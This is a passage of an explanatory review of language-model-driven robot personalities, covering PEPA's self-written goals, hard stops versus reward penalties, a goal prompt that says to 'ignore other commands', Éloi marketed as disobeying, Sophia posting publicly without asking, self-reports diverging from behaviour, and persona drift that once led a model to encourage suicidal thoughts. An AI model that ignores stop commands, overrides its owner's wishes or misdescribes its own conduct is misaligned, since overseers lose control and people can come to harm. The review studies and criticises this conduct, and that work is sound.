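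In a second test, each personality faced the same three situations ten times. The table shows how often each personality chose each action. The paper merges some categories, so a few of the "explore" choices may have been something else, such as pausing to think.

| Personality | High battery, at home | Told to explore on a low battery | Asked for affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Rest 10 | Explore 10 | Affection 8, rest 2 |
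| Playful | Explore 5, rest 5 | Explore 8, rest 1, return 1 | Affection 10 |
| Cautious | Rest 8, think or explore 2 | Explore 6, rest 2, return 2 | Affection 10 |
| Working | Rest 8, return or affection 2 | Explore 6, rest 3, return 1 | Affection 10 |
| Curious | Think 4, rest 4, positive emotion 2 | Explore 8, rest 2 | Affection 10 |

The personalities differed most in the first situation, where nobody had asked for anything. When someone asked for affection, they behaved almost identically. In the low-battery situation, Lazy explored every time, more often than any other personality, although the paper's text describes Lazy as consistently prioritising rest.

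The physical robot, running the policy from the third day, took the lift, climbed stairs, expressed emotions and went to charge itself. In the physical trials, Liu and colleagues counted successes only on the stairs, where their navigation method succeeded in all ten attempts and a simpler method failed in all ten. This result is useful for building such a robot, but it doesn't test personality.

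### The same request on a low battery

The following calculation shows how a personality can outweigh caution. It is an illustration, and apart from the energy costs the numbers are invented.

An energetic robot and a lazy one both have 20% battery. Their owner asks each to go upstairs and check whether the meeting room is free. According to the project page, one trip uses 10% to 15% of the battery, so a round trip would use 20% to 30%, and either robot would probably run out of power before getting back.

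| | Energetic, go | Energetic, rest | Lazy, go | Lazy, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the personality (intrinsic) | +8 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Fulfilling the request (extrinsic) | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Low-battery penalty (extrinsic) | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | +5 | 0 | −5 | +2 |

The energetic robot goes upstairs and gets stranded, while the lazy one stays where it is. Both have the same penalty for low battery, but the energetic robot's personality reward is large enough to cancel it.

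That night, the language model could double the penalty to −12. The total for going would then be −1, and the energetic robot would rest. But if a floor it had never visited earned +12 for novelty, the total would be +3 and the robot would go. The weakness of a soft penalty is that, however large it is, a larger reward can outweigh it.

A hard stop works differently. Before the robot starts a trip, the execution layer compares the energy it needs with the charge that is left. If the trip needs up to 30% and the robot has 20%, the layer rejects it, whether the reward is 5 or 500:

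a* = argmax R_total(s, a), over the actions a in A_safe(s)

A_safe(s) contains only the actions that pass the check, and the planner picks the best one. The personality can still determine whether the robot rests, sulks or asks its owner to carry it to the charger.

Hard stops have drawbacks too. This one would keep the robot downstairs even if its owner had fallen upstairs and needed it to bring her a phone. The stop also has to be safe, because a robot that freezes halfway up a staircase is a hazard. Designers should probably reserve hard stops for a few serious limits and use penalties for everything else.

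PEPA has some hard limits in Sys1, but many of its battery rules are goals written by the language model. The model can rewrite these every night, even those that sound absolute, such as Lazy's rule that below 20% battery it may only rest, stay idle or go home. Lazy's published goals for the second day required it to go home below 30%, but its goals for the third day don't include that rule. In the low-battery test, across the five personalities, the robot explored in about 38 of 50 trials. Liu and colleagues don't say how low the battery was, so some of these trips may have been safe.

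European law will give manufacturers another reason to keep hard stops separate from anything that learns. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to cecheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour among its central additions. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex requires autonomous mobile machines to have, "where relevant", a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely, and the machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. A summary from the European Parliament adds that an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A fixed battery check would avoid that assessment, but one that a language model rewrites every night might need it.

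### Agreeableness as obedience

PEPA gives each of the Big Five traits a practical meaning. For example, openness is the tendency to explore, and agreeableness is responsiveness to commands. Liu and colleagues never varied agreeableness in their experiments, so they have no results on how a disagreeable robot would behave.

This definition ties manners to obedience, although the two are separate in people. A blunt employee may still do everything the boss asks. The non-agreeable version of NICO could look angry after a wrong guess without ignoring anyone's instructions. Under PEPA's definition, a designer who wanted a gruff robot would also get one that responds less to commands, possibly including "stop". A very agreeable robot, on the other hand, would be more willing to climb the stairs on an almost empty battery because a visitor told it to.

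Obedience was also hard to predict from the descriptions. Working is supposed to carry out its owner's instructions diligently, yet it followed the order to explore in only 6 of 10 trials, while Lazy followed it in all 10. This may be because Lazy's description says it prefers resting only when it has no explicit instruction. Refusing was arguably the better choice on a low battery.

It would be safer if the personality did not affect whether the robot obeys "stop" or who may command it. A gruff robot could then complain about going upstairs but would still halt when told to. However, one of PEPA's prompts gives an example of a well-written goal that tells the robot to return to base when the battery is below 30% and "ignore other commands". Those commands would include a warning that the robot is about to step on the cat, and the language model may well copy the instruction into the goals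 of any personality.

Animotion Robotics (2026), a San Francisco startup, claims that its bionic robot Éloi weighs requests against its own preferences and may choose not to respond, and it advertises this disobedience as a feature. The announcement includes no tests of the claim, and so far Éloi exists only as a digital character on the company's website. The idea could work for a companion robot. Nicobo already responds according to its simulated mood, and some owners love it. Éloi isn't meant for chores either (39 of its 42 degrees of freedom are in its face), so a refusal would be only a minor inconvenience to its owner.

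Animotion also plans for Éloi to say that its eyes feel tired, instead of showing an error code, when a part wears out. This could make refusals confusing, because when Éloi doesn't answer, its owner may not know whether it is refusing because of its mood or has a broken microphone.

### Goals that nobody asked for

The main argument for self-generated goals is that a robot can keep doing useful work without supervision. Liu and colleagues give the example of a planetary rover that finds an odd rock formation and can't wait for instructions from Earth. They also describe a companion for an older person that decides when to start a conversation and when to leave them alone.

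In *Sophia*, a forerunner of PEPA, Sun, Hong and Zhang (2025) ran an agent in a web browser for 36 hours with a simulated user. During one six-hour period when the user was idle, the agent completed 13 tasks it had set itself, such as reading documentation and reorganising its memory. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether a user would have found these tasks worthwhile.

The argument against this is that the user can't easily predict or veto the goals. One of Sophia's goals was to publish a reading list on a community forum and reply to the first three comments. This was harmless in an offline test, but many people would want to be asked before their software posted in public. Sophia had safeguards, including five fixed principles and a second language model that rejected unsafe or illogical plans, but neither of these involved asking the user.

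A robot can do more damage. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, warn that a robot exploring on its own might search a personal bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. Its owner can't reliably guess its goals by imagining what she would do, since language models choose goals differently from people, at least in the experiment reported in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), which didn't involve a robot. Knowing the persona helps a little. "Curious" tells her that the robot will explore, but not that it will explore her bedroom this afternoon. (There is also evidence that risk-tolerant personas act less safely, which a later section covers.)

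Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, start with the user instead. She says what she wants, perhaps vaguely, such as "Place the apples where they belong". A language model asks questions and restates the purpose until she confirms it. Other models then turn it into missions, and each mission into a drive, a formula that reaches zero when the mission is complete. For moving a red apple to the right side of a table, the drive is:

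drive = max(0, 0.5 − x_red)

x_red is the apple's position across the table. The drive is 0.3 when x_red is 0.2, and zero when x_red is 0.5 or more. The robot still works out for itself how to move the apple.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 45 vague requests to imitate non-experts and tested them. Descriptions of the purpose came much closer to the intended one when the user answered questions. The questioning took an average of 3 rounds if the user also supplied a picture and 4.5 if not, and some cases took 11. For the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, 6 of 15 sets of drives were still invalid. They also tested the full system on a robot, in simulated and physical setups. Over ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently completed a simple task with a cylinder and a button in three or four steps.

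This method gives the user a veto, but it requires her to have a purpose in mind, so it doesn't help a robot that has nothing to do. PEPA could use the same confirmation step. It revises its goals only once a day and writes them as three to five short rules, which an owner could read and cross out. The reward adjustments would be harder for her to check because the model writes them as Python code. If she deleted the goal of exploring the top floor, the code might still reward the robot for going there.

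## Testing whether people and questionnaires find the intended personality

Researchers test a robot's personality by counting its actions, giving its language model a personality questionnaire, or asking people who observe it. The results can differ because each method measures something different. PEPA counted the actions of a robot its designers had described as lazy, and found that it went exploring in all ten trials when told to do so on a low battery. On a questionnaire, the language model would probably have agreed that it likes to rest, and a visitor who saw the robot idling beside its charger might also have called it lazy.

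### Asking the model, asking people and counting actions

The easiest method is to have the model answer a personality questionnaire in character. This shows whether the persona affects the model, and whether "extremely talkative" produces a higher score than "a bit talkative". Researchers can repeat the test thousands of times without a robot. Mobi's matching scores on two questionnaires are evidence of this kind. But if the prompt describes the model as careful, and the model then agrees with the statement "I am careful", it is doing little more than repeating the prompt.

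People can also meet the robot, or watch it on video, and fill in the questionnaire about it. Their ratings measure perceived personality and include the effects of the robot's voice, face and gestures. Only people's judgments can show whether a trait is recognizable to them. However, people often give a robot they like higher ratings on everything, and they see only a small part of what it does.

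Finally, researchers can log the robot's actions or have observers count them. This is the most direct way to find out whether a persona changes what a robot does, but researchers have to decide beforehand which actions count as cautious, for example. The results may also apply only to the task tested.

Suppose the designers of Dot, the invented hospital guide, want to make it cautious. On a questionnaire, its language model selects "strongly agree" for an item about thinking before acting. Visitors also find Dot cautious, because it speaks slowly and keeps saying "let me check". But according to its logs, it drives through a crowded hall as fast as before. Designers who looked only at the questionnaire and the visitors' ratings would think they had succeeded.

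### Whether the answers predict the behaviour

When a language model isn't controlling a robot, its questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how it acts. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 models with their choices in tasks that psychologists use on people. One task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards win points and bad cards lose them. Another measured sycophancy by checking whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and honesty, including whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

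Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction found in research on people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, at 82%.

The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona, written in three different ways, and tested whether the results showed which models had it. The questionnaire scores for agreeableness showed this clearly, with coefficients between 3.6 and 4.4, where 0 would mean that the score contained no information about the persona. The coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, and some were not significant. A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

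This is a fairly harsh test of an agreeable persona. Most designers would want a robot that is kind to its owner and still keeps its opinion when she disagrees. Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2.

The same team, with one new member, took up this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They tested 11 models with both Big Five statements and questions about the task itself. A Big Five statement might be about being cautious in general, and a task question about intending to turn over the cards carefully in this game. The Big Five answers barely predicted behaviour, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the three tasks below. The task questions predicted it better, but mainly when the model answered them and did the task in the same conversation.

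| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The drop for sycophancy suggests that asking the questions had changed the model's behaviour. The model acted in line with its answers about how far it would go along with other people when those answers were still in the conversation, but behaved differently without them. A robot working in a kitchen will not have a recent questionnaire in its prompt, so the separate conversations are the more relevant test.

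Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 personas. These generally made the models' answers more consistent from one conversation to another, but didn't make any model's behaviour match its answers. For honesty, the correlation between the two even fell, from 0.53 to 0.38.

Questionnaires made for people may ask about the wrong things. To check this, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the people's ratings averaged only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated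 it slightly more guarded.

Contreras's study is the best independent support for the gap, since it was preregistered and used different models, questions and raters. However, it is a single-author preprint and tested the models' default behaviour rather than assigned personas. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. All 25 models rated themselves low on impulsiveness, but most then acted impulsively in scenarios based on the same questionnaire statements.

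Contreras also found a problem with using language models as judges. On responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three judge models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is only suggestive, because the study covered 25 models, but it is a reason to be cautious about persona studies that rely on such judges, including Krabbe and Shi's comparison of fine-tuning and prompting.

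A persona seems to change how a model talks more reliably than what it decides. This would reconcile these results with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, whose trait adjectives changed the models' social media posts as well as their test answers. Writing a post in character is much more like answering a questionnaire in character than like deciding how many cards to turn over. Changing how the model talks may be enough for a robot that only talks, but not for one whose planner uses the same model to choose its actions.

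### Which personalities people noticed

People usually notice a persona when it is strong. Becker and colleagues prompted Vicuna, an open model based on Meta's LLaMA, to play an art teacher who was either agreeable or not. Before putting it on the NICO robot, they had 66 people each read one of two chats in which the model tried to guess a word. The agreeable version asked polite, useful questions, while the other made snarky comments and showed little interest. Readers rated the agreeable version 5.00 for agreeableness and the other 2.38. They also rated the agreeable version as more conscientious (5.50 against 4.33), more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33) and more intelligent.

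The 63 people who later played the drawing game with NICO noticed the same differences in agreeableness and emotional stability, but not in conscientiousness. That may be because both versions of the robot kept trying to guess the drawing. On five-point scales, they rated the agreeable version 3.80 for likeability and the other version 2.48. They also felt safer with the agreeable version (3.57 against 3.14), although both had the same body.

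The robot's gestures and facial expressions also differed between the two groups, so the game can't show how much of the impression came from the language model. The online study used only text, which isolates the language model's effect, and the gap in agreeableness there was even larger. But each persona was represented by a single chat, so the ratings may partly reflect that chat rather than the persona in general.

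Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience*, tested smaller differences on a physical NAO robot. They first showed 50 people a 15-second video of the robot introducing itself as a restaurant greeter, to find out what personality people expect from it. People expected it to be very conscientious and not at all anxious. GPT-4o then wrote backstories for this baseline personality and two variations, one highly extraverted and one highly neurotic. The prompt combined the backstory with a note on speaking style, so the neurotic robot hesitated and said "um". A human operator approved every line before the robot spoke it, but stepped in at most once per hundred lines.

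Another 66 people each did three well-being exercises, including one called Three Good Things, with one of these robots. The robot took turns with them as a fellow participant. Afterwards they rated its personality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Baseline robot | Extraverted robot | Neurotic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived extraversion | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Perceived neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
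| Perceived conscientiousness | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The robot's personality accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived extraversion and 15% in neuroticism (measured by partial eta squared, which excludes variation explained by other factors). Both effects are large by the usual conventions. But the "highly neurotic" robot scored 0.40, which is only moderately neurotic by Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs. This fits the earlier finding that models struggle to write anxious characters, although people may also hesitate to call a small, polite robot neurotic.

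Group averages can differ significantly even when some people don't see the trait. If we picked one person at random from the baseline group and one from the extraverted group, the baseline robot would get the higher extraversion rating about 29% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. The same calculation for NICO's agreeableness gives 15%. A designer who wants nearly every visitor to recognise a trait therefore needs a stronger contrast than one that only shifts the average rating.

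Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues got a clearer contrast in *Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) by making the trait visible in the robot's actions. Their robot had two arms and a head with movable ears and eyelids, and GPT-4o chose what it said and did. Twenty people made either a pizza or a gin and tonic with it, once when it was curious and once when it wasn't. One ingredient was in a closed container that the robot couldn't see into. The curious robot could shake the container, guess that there was something solid inside, ask for help with the lid and look in.

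Eighteen of the 20 participants said the version of the robot designed to be curious was more curious. The version accounted for roughly 24% of the variation in scores on a questionnaire about curiosity. Participants also found the curious version more human-like and lifelike, but not significantly more intelligent.

One participant thought the version meant to be incurious was the curious one. In that session, the robot had trouble reaching objects and kept asking for help, which came across as curiosity. So a technical fault can make a robot seem to have a trait that nobody designed.

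In text-only tests, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the traits people would attribute to a model changed with its role and speaking style, even when the personality description stayed the same. A description that made a robot art teacher seem warm may therefore need another test before it is used for a robot hospital guide.

These findings fit the doubts about subtle personalities raised at Ashok and colleagues' workshop. Hasan and colleagues also tested only opposite extremes. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a subtle contrast when they compared moderate and high extraversion. People noticed the difference, though far from unanimously.

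### What the personality changed

Making a robot likeable doesn't necessarily make it more useful. Becker and colleagues expected the agreeable NICO to motivate people and help them do better in the drawing game. They found no significant difference in motivation, and people didn't spend significantly longer with the agreeable robot. Its partners scored 6.60 out of 12 and the others 6.39, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The study had enough participants to detect a large effect but could have missed a small one.

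The paper's abstract nevertheless suggests that an agreeable and open robot can improve performance. This claim is based on how participants perceived the robot's personality, not on the persona it was assigned. Participants who rated the robot as more agreeable tended to score higher, whichever version they had met (τ = 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with perceived openness was slightly weaker, at 0.20.

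Becker and colleagues suggest that an encouraging robot may help some people draw better. It is at least as plausible that participants found the robot more pleasant because it had guessed their drawings correctly, since they rated it after the game. The paper also compares ten ratings with the score. If the ratings were independent and none were related to the score, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would look significant. The random assignment to personas is much better evidence, and it showed no benefit.

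Zhang and colleagues did find differences in how people felt after the exercises. The table shows the averages before and after, with the effect size d, which is the change measured in standard deviations. No change in the baseline group was significant.

| | Extraverted robot | Neurotic robot | Baseline robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal (how energised people felt) | 4.24 to 5.57 (d = 1.35) | 4.22 to 4.91 (d = 0.63) | 4.77 to 4.68 |
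| Control | 4.67 to 5.71 (d = 1.01) | 5.04 to 5.52 (d = 0.43) | 5.36 to 4.95 |
| Valence (how pleasant they felt) | 5.33 to 6.05 (d = 0.76) | 5.22 to 5.65 (d = 0.49) | 5.55 to 4.95 |

People also enjoyed the extraverted robot most. It scored 5.91 out of 7 for overall experience, compared with 4.88 for the neurotic robot and 4.70 for the baseline.

Surprisingly, the anxious robot made people feel better. Many participants described it as human-like, and one thought it seemed like a person "trying to get by in the world". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have led people to take the exercises more seriously. But the baseline group started higher on all three measures, so part of the difference could be regression to the mean. The researchers also measured these feelings right after the session, so the improvement may not have lasted.

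In the cooking study, the personality changed the robot's behaviour as well as people's impressions of it. In the logs, the curious robot more often combined several actions in one turn, such as looking at the table, asking a question and then picking something up. Its sessions averaged 9 minutes and 55 seconds, compared with 6 minutes and 39 seconds for the other version.

This seems to contradict the text-only studies, in which personas barely affected decisions. The difference is probably in the prompt, which gave the robot "the curiosity of a little child" but also instructed it to ask questions about the task and explore objects. Leusmann and colleagues had hoped that a general description of the character would be enough, but they ended up adding explicit instructions that resembled if-statements, partly because the model tended to forget things. Their results show that a prompt can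 make a physical robot act curiously, but not that the word "curious" would do so by itself. They suggest that designers should specify the actions they want along with the trait.

### Different tasks, different preferences

The curious robot was slower and took more effort to work with, but 14 of the 20 participants preferred it, often saying that it felt more natural and interactive. Four preferred the other version, and one critic said he uses a robot to get something done, not to be friends with it. Participants liked the curious robot significantly more when making cocktails, but not when making pizza. This difference may be chance, since only ten people made each recipe, and it is hard to see why cocktails would call for more curiosity than pizza. One participant gave a more convincing example of how the task could matter, asking whether anyone would want a curious robot to shake a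 pan of hot oil.

A robot's effect may also depend on the user's own personality. In the well-being study, less extraverted people gained more confidence about improving their mental health from the extraverted robot, while very extraverted people gained almost none. With the other two robots, more extraverted people tended to gain more confidence. The effect was medium-sized (f² = 0.24), but only 21 people met the extraverted robot. Earlier studies also found conflicting results on whether people do better with a robot that resembles them or one that complements them, so it would be premature to match robots to users on this basis.

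A machine's personality can also affect people's opinions of it and their behavior in opposite ways. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people chatted with text-only agents about giving to charity. They trusted the pessimistic agents less and thought them less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. This is only a tendency, because the agents' overall personality had no significant effect on donations. Still, it is a reason for people who build robots to raise funds or remind patients to take their medicine to measure the outcome as well as how much people like the robot.

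### One meeting, with older models

Participants in these robot studies met each robot only once or watched it on video. A snarky remark that is funny during a drawing game may become tiresome after a few weeks, and the robot's own behaviour can change over longer interactions.

The participants weren't typical customers either. Most of the people who met NICO were students. Leusmann and colleagues recruited 20 people, 16 of them men, and chose people who were comfortable with technology so that the novelty of a moving robot wouldn't distort the results. This makes the comparison between the two versions cleaner, but someone who has never met a robot might be alarmed when one starts poking bottles.

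Several of the models are also old. Vicuna dates from 2023, and the cooking robot used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Even the 2026 study by Hasan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o-mini. Text-only research has moved to newer models faster, and Contreras still found the gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour in much newer models.

A newer model would probably play NICO's art teacher more convincingly than Vicuna did, so the ratings may underestimate what a designer could achieve today. But people may perceive the same persona differently when the model changes. Zhang and colleagues expect their prompts to keep producing the intended traits as models improve, because the prompts describe specific behaviours and ways of speaking. This is plausible, but they tested only GPT-4o, so a team that replaces its robot's model should repeat the ratings and check the action logs again.

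## Why the personality changes over time and what keeps it stable

Suppose the designers of Dot, the invented hospital guide, let one conversation run all day instead of starting a new one for each visitor. In the morning, Dot is warm, unhurried and a little dry, as its prompt specifies. At eleven it leads a crying man to the chapel and makes no jokes. At noon a volunteer asks it to speak more slowly, and it then does so whenever she comes past. By four it greets everybody with "I'd be happy to assist you with that today!" and no longer has the manner its prompt specifies.

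Only the four o'clock greeting is persona drift. Dropping the jokes on the way to the chapel is ordinary variation between situations, which Luo and colleagues count as part of having a personality. Slowing down for the volunteer is adaptation, which the designers wanted, just as PEPA's designers wanted PEPA to revise its goals every night.

The designers can tell drift from variation by putting Dot back in the morning's situation and seeing whether the dry humour returns. Telling drift from adaptation is harder, because a robot that has learned to be brisk with impatient visitors may behave just like one that has drifted into impatience. The difference is whether the designers intended the change, so they need to write down beforehand which parts of the character may change.

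### How far a situation moves the answers

In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured, without using a robot, how much a situation alone shifts a language model's personality scores. They gave four models and two agent frameworks a Big Five questionnaire, described one of 12 situations to them in a line such as "You have recently experienced job loss", and gave them the questionnaire again. Six situations were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events. Each trait was scored out of 60.

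After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash became up to 9.3 points more extraverted after a wedding or the start of a relationship. Places mostly had milder effects, but the conscientiousness of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework that lets models work as agents, fell by nearly 20 points in several of them. AutoGen was running on GPT-4o-mini, which typically lost about 2 points by itself. A robot also combines a model with a lot of other software, so designers should test the personality of the complete system as well as the model's.

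These numbers probably exaggerate the instability. The prompt explicitly instructs the model to consider the situation, so a model told it has lost its job arguably should answer like someone who has. A robot would more often hear that its user had lost a job, which is a different test. The paper is also inconsistent in places. In the text, divorce moved Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 12 points on three traits, but in the summary table Claude has the smallest reaction to divorce of any model.

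The persona assigned to GPT-4o-mini changed how it reacted to a divorce. A highly extraverted version lost 3.3 points of extraversion, while a very introverted one gained 0.7. Some of this may be because a score near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

### Why a persona fades

The oldest explanation is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier text when it chooses its next word. The weights add up to 1, so each new line of conversation can take weight away from the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 400-word persona would get half of it after 400 words of conversation and 5% after 7,600. Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so this only illustrates the direction. Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024, after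 finding that Llama 2 70B had drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to another copy of itself. That model is long out of date, but researchers still usually start from this explanation.

Another possibility is that a model falls back into the character its makers trained into it, the polite and helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle, and answer 240 questions in every role. They then found the assistant's direction much as researchers find a trait's, by subtracting one average of the model's internal activity from another:

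Assistant Axis = μ_assistant − μ_roles

μ_assistant is the average activity without a role and μ_roles is the average over the roles. The further the activity points along this direction, the more the model is behaving as its default assistant. Consultants and reviewers are close to the assistant end, while ghosts and bards are at the other. The traits closest to the assistant differ a little between models but include calm, methodical and patient, and the most distant include flippant and sarcastic. Dot's character is therefore probably close to the assistant already, whereas Caleb, the teasing kitchen arm, has further to fall.

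Lu and colleagues found that models that started out as the assistant could move away from that character. Coding and how-to questions kept them in it, but emotional confessions and questions about their own workings did not. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. A home robot is likely to encounter both kinds of conversation, since its owner may tell it about a bad day and ask whether it gets lonely when she is out.

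*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on movement in the other direction, from an assigned character back to the assistant. In that work, models stopped following behavioural instructions as a conversation went on and returned to their default replies.

Models also adapt to whoever they are talking to. Their training rewards agreeable replies, and a long conversation gives them more to agree with. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, and compared each model's style with its style when debating a copy of itself. The models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed relatively little, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation, whereas GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily.

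*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) studied an extreme form of this called echoing, in which a model takes over its partner's role. For example, a client might start advising the adviser. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which two models were talking. No people took part in the conversations in either study, so the results don't show how much a human user would change a robot's personality. It seems plausible that a chatty robot would become terser with a terse owner.

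### Drift in long working sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in real use instead of staged conversations. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with text-based coding assistants, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then deleted the copy. A fresh assistant tends to reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may choose Python and explain why. Another model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

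They also asked the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. In the main comparison, which used one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. Among the models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83.

Drift often appeared by the first measurement and didn't build up steadily afterwards. Sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much as the original session, while filler text without content did not. This is evidence against fading attention as the main cause of this kind of drift, because filler should dilute a prompt as much as real conversation does.

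When a session becomes too long, coding assistants compress it into a summary and continue from there. Across 169 such compressions, the average change was only −0.03 points, so compression neither restored the original character nor made the drift worse.

These results may not apply directly to robots, because the models had no assigned character. A robot like Haru is supposed to have favourites, so choosing Python would not be a fault. In the main comparison, all 23 models read a session produced by a Claude model, so many were picking up another model's manner. The size of the drift also depends on the judge. Over the full set of sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17 points, but the five judges disagreed even about its direction.

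Some of the effects could be measured without a judge. After the long session, Claude models more often added an introduction or formatting when told to output only a single command. Several other models wrote far more than usual, at least ten times as much in the worst cases. A robot's software might fail to read such replies. The long session didn't harm the models' commands when they continued the same coding task with their usual tools, so a planner that issues structured commands may be less vulnerable than these results suggest.

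Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model in its default character, which seems to conflict with all this. But they tracked the model's internal activity during the task, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the task with personal questions. A model could stay close to its default character while it fixes a bug and still answer differently when someone asks what it likes.

### Measuring drift

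Luo and Laban's measure of drift is simple enough for a robot team to copy. Before the conversation, they asked the model fixed questions about its character's concerns, emotions and motives. They repeated the questions during the conversation, turned each answer into an embedding, and computed:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(A_t))

A₀ is the first answer, A_t is the answer at turn t, and E turns an answer into its embedding. The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In the following example, Dot is asked what it likes about its job. The answers and the two-number embeddings are invented.

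| When | Dot's answer | Embedding | Cosine | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first visitor | "Lost people. There's no shortage of them." | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Turn 5 | "People who are lost. I have a map, so we get along." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Turn 40 | "I love making every visitor's day a great experience!" | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A drift of 0.04 may be noise, because models seldom word an answer the same way twice. To measure the noise, the designers could ask the question ten times before the first visitor arrives. If those ten answers already differ by 0.05 on average, the drift at turn 5 is noise, but the drift at turn 40 isn't. Luo and Laban reduced this noise by making the model always choose its most probable next word.

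Questions to the robot about itself should be asked in a copy of the conversation, as in ContextEcho. Otherwise its answers become part of the conversation and, as Kocielnik and colleagues' results suggest, may bring its behaviour back towards the intended personality and hide the drift.

A more serious weakness is that the measure relies on the model's descriptions of itself. According to Leins and colleagues, these can stay in character while the model's spontaneous behaviour drifts. An embedding may also capture the topic of an answer better than its tone, so curt and kind versions of the same directions could have almost identical embeddings. Dot's designers should therefore also track how often the robot jokes, how long its replies are and how fast it drives.

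### Reminders, anchors and steering

Leins and colleagues rated spontaneous behaviour instead and found large changes. In 1,200 text conversations of 28 turns, four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so recent models have this problem too. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest exchange for 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

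Some of this fall may be natural, because a student who has already described her distractions might move on to other things. But reminding the model of its persona slowed the fall, which suggests that at least part of it was drift.

The researchers tried three kinds of reminder. The first told the model in two sentences to remember its persona, and the second repeated the whole persona. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those from turn 4 and wrote specific instructions about what had changed. The software sent the reminders either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or only when the total had moved by more than about 4 points.

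| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Slowed the later decline by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | When the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions | When the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

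The percentages cover only the period after turn 8, when the reminders could first have an effect. The scores had already dropped steeply by then, so even with the specific instructions they ended well below where they started. A robot team should probably start giving reminders before turn 8.

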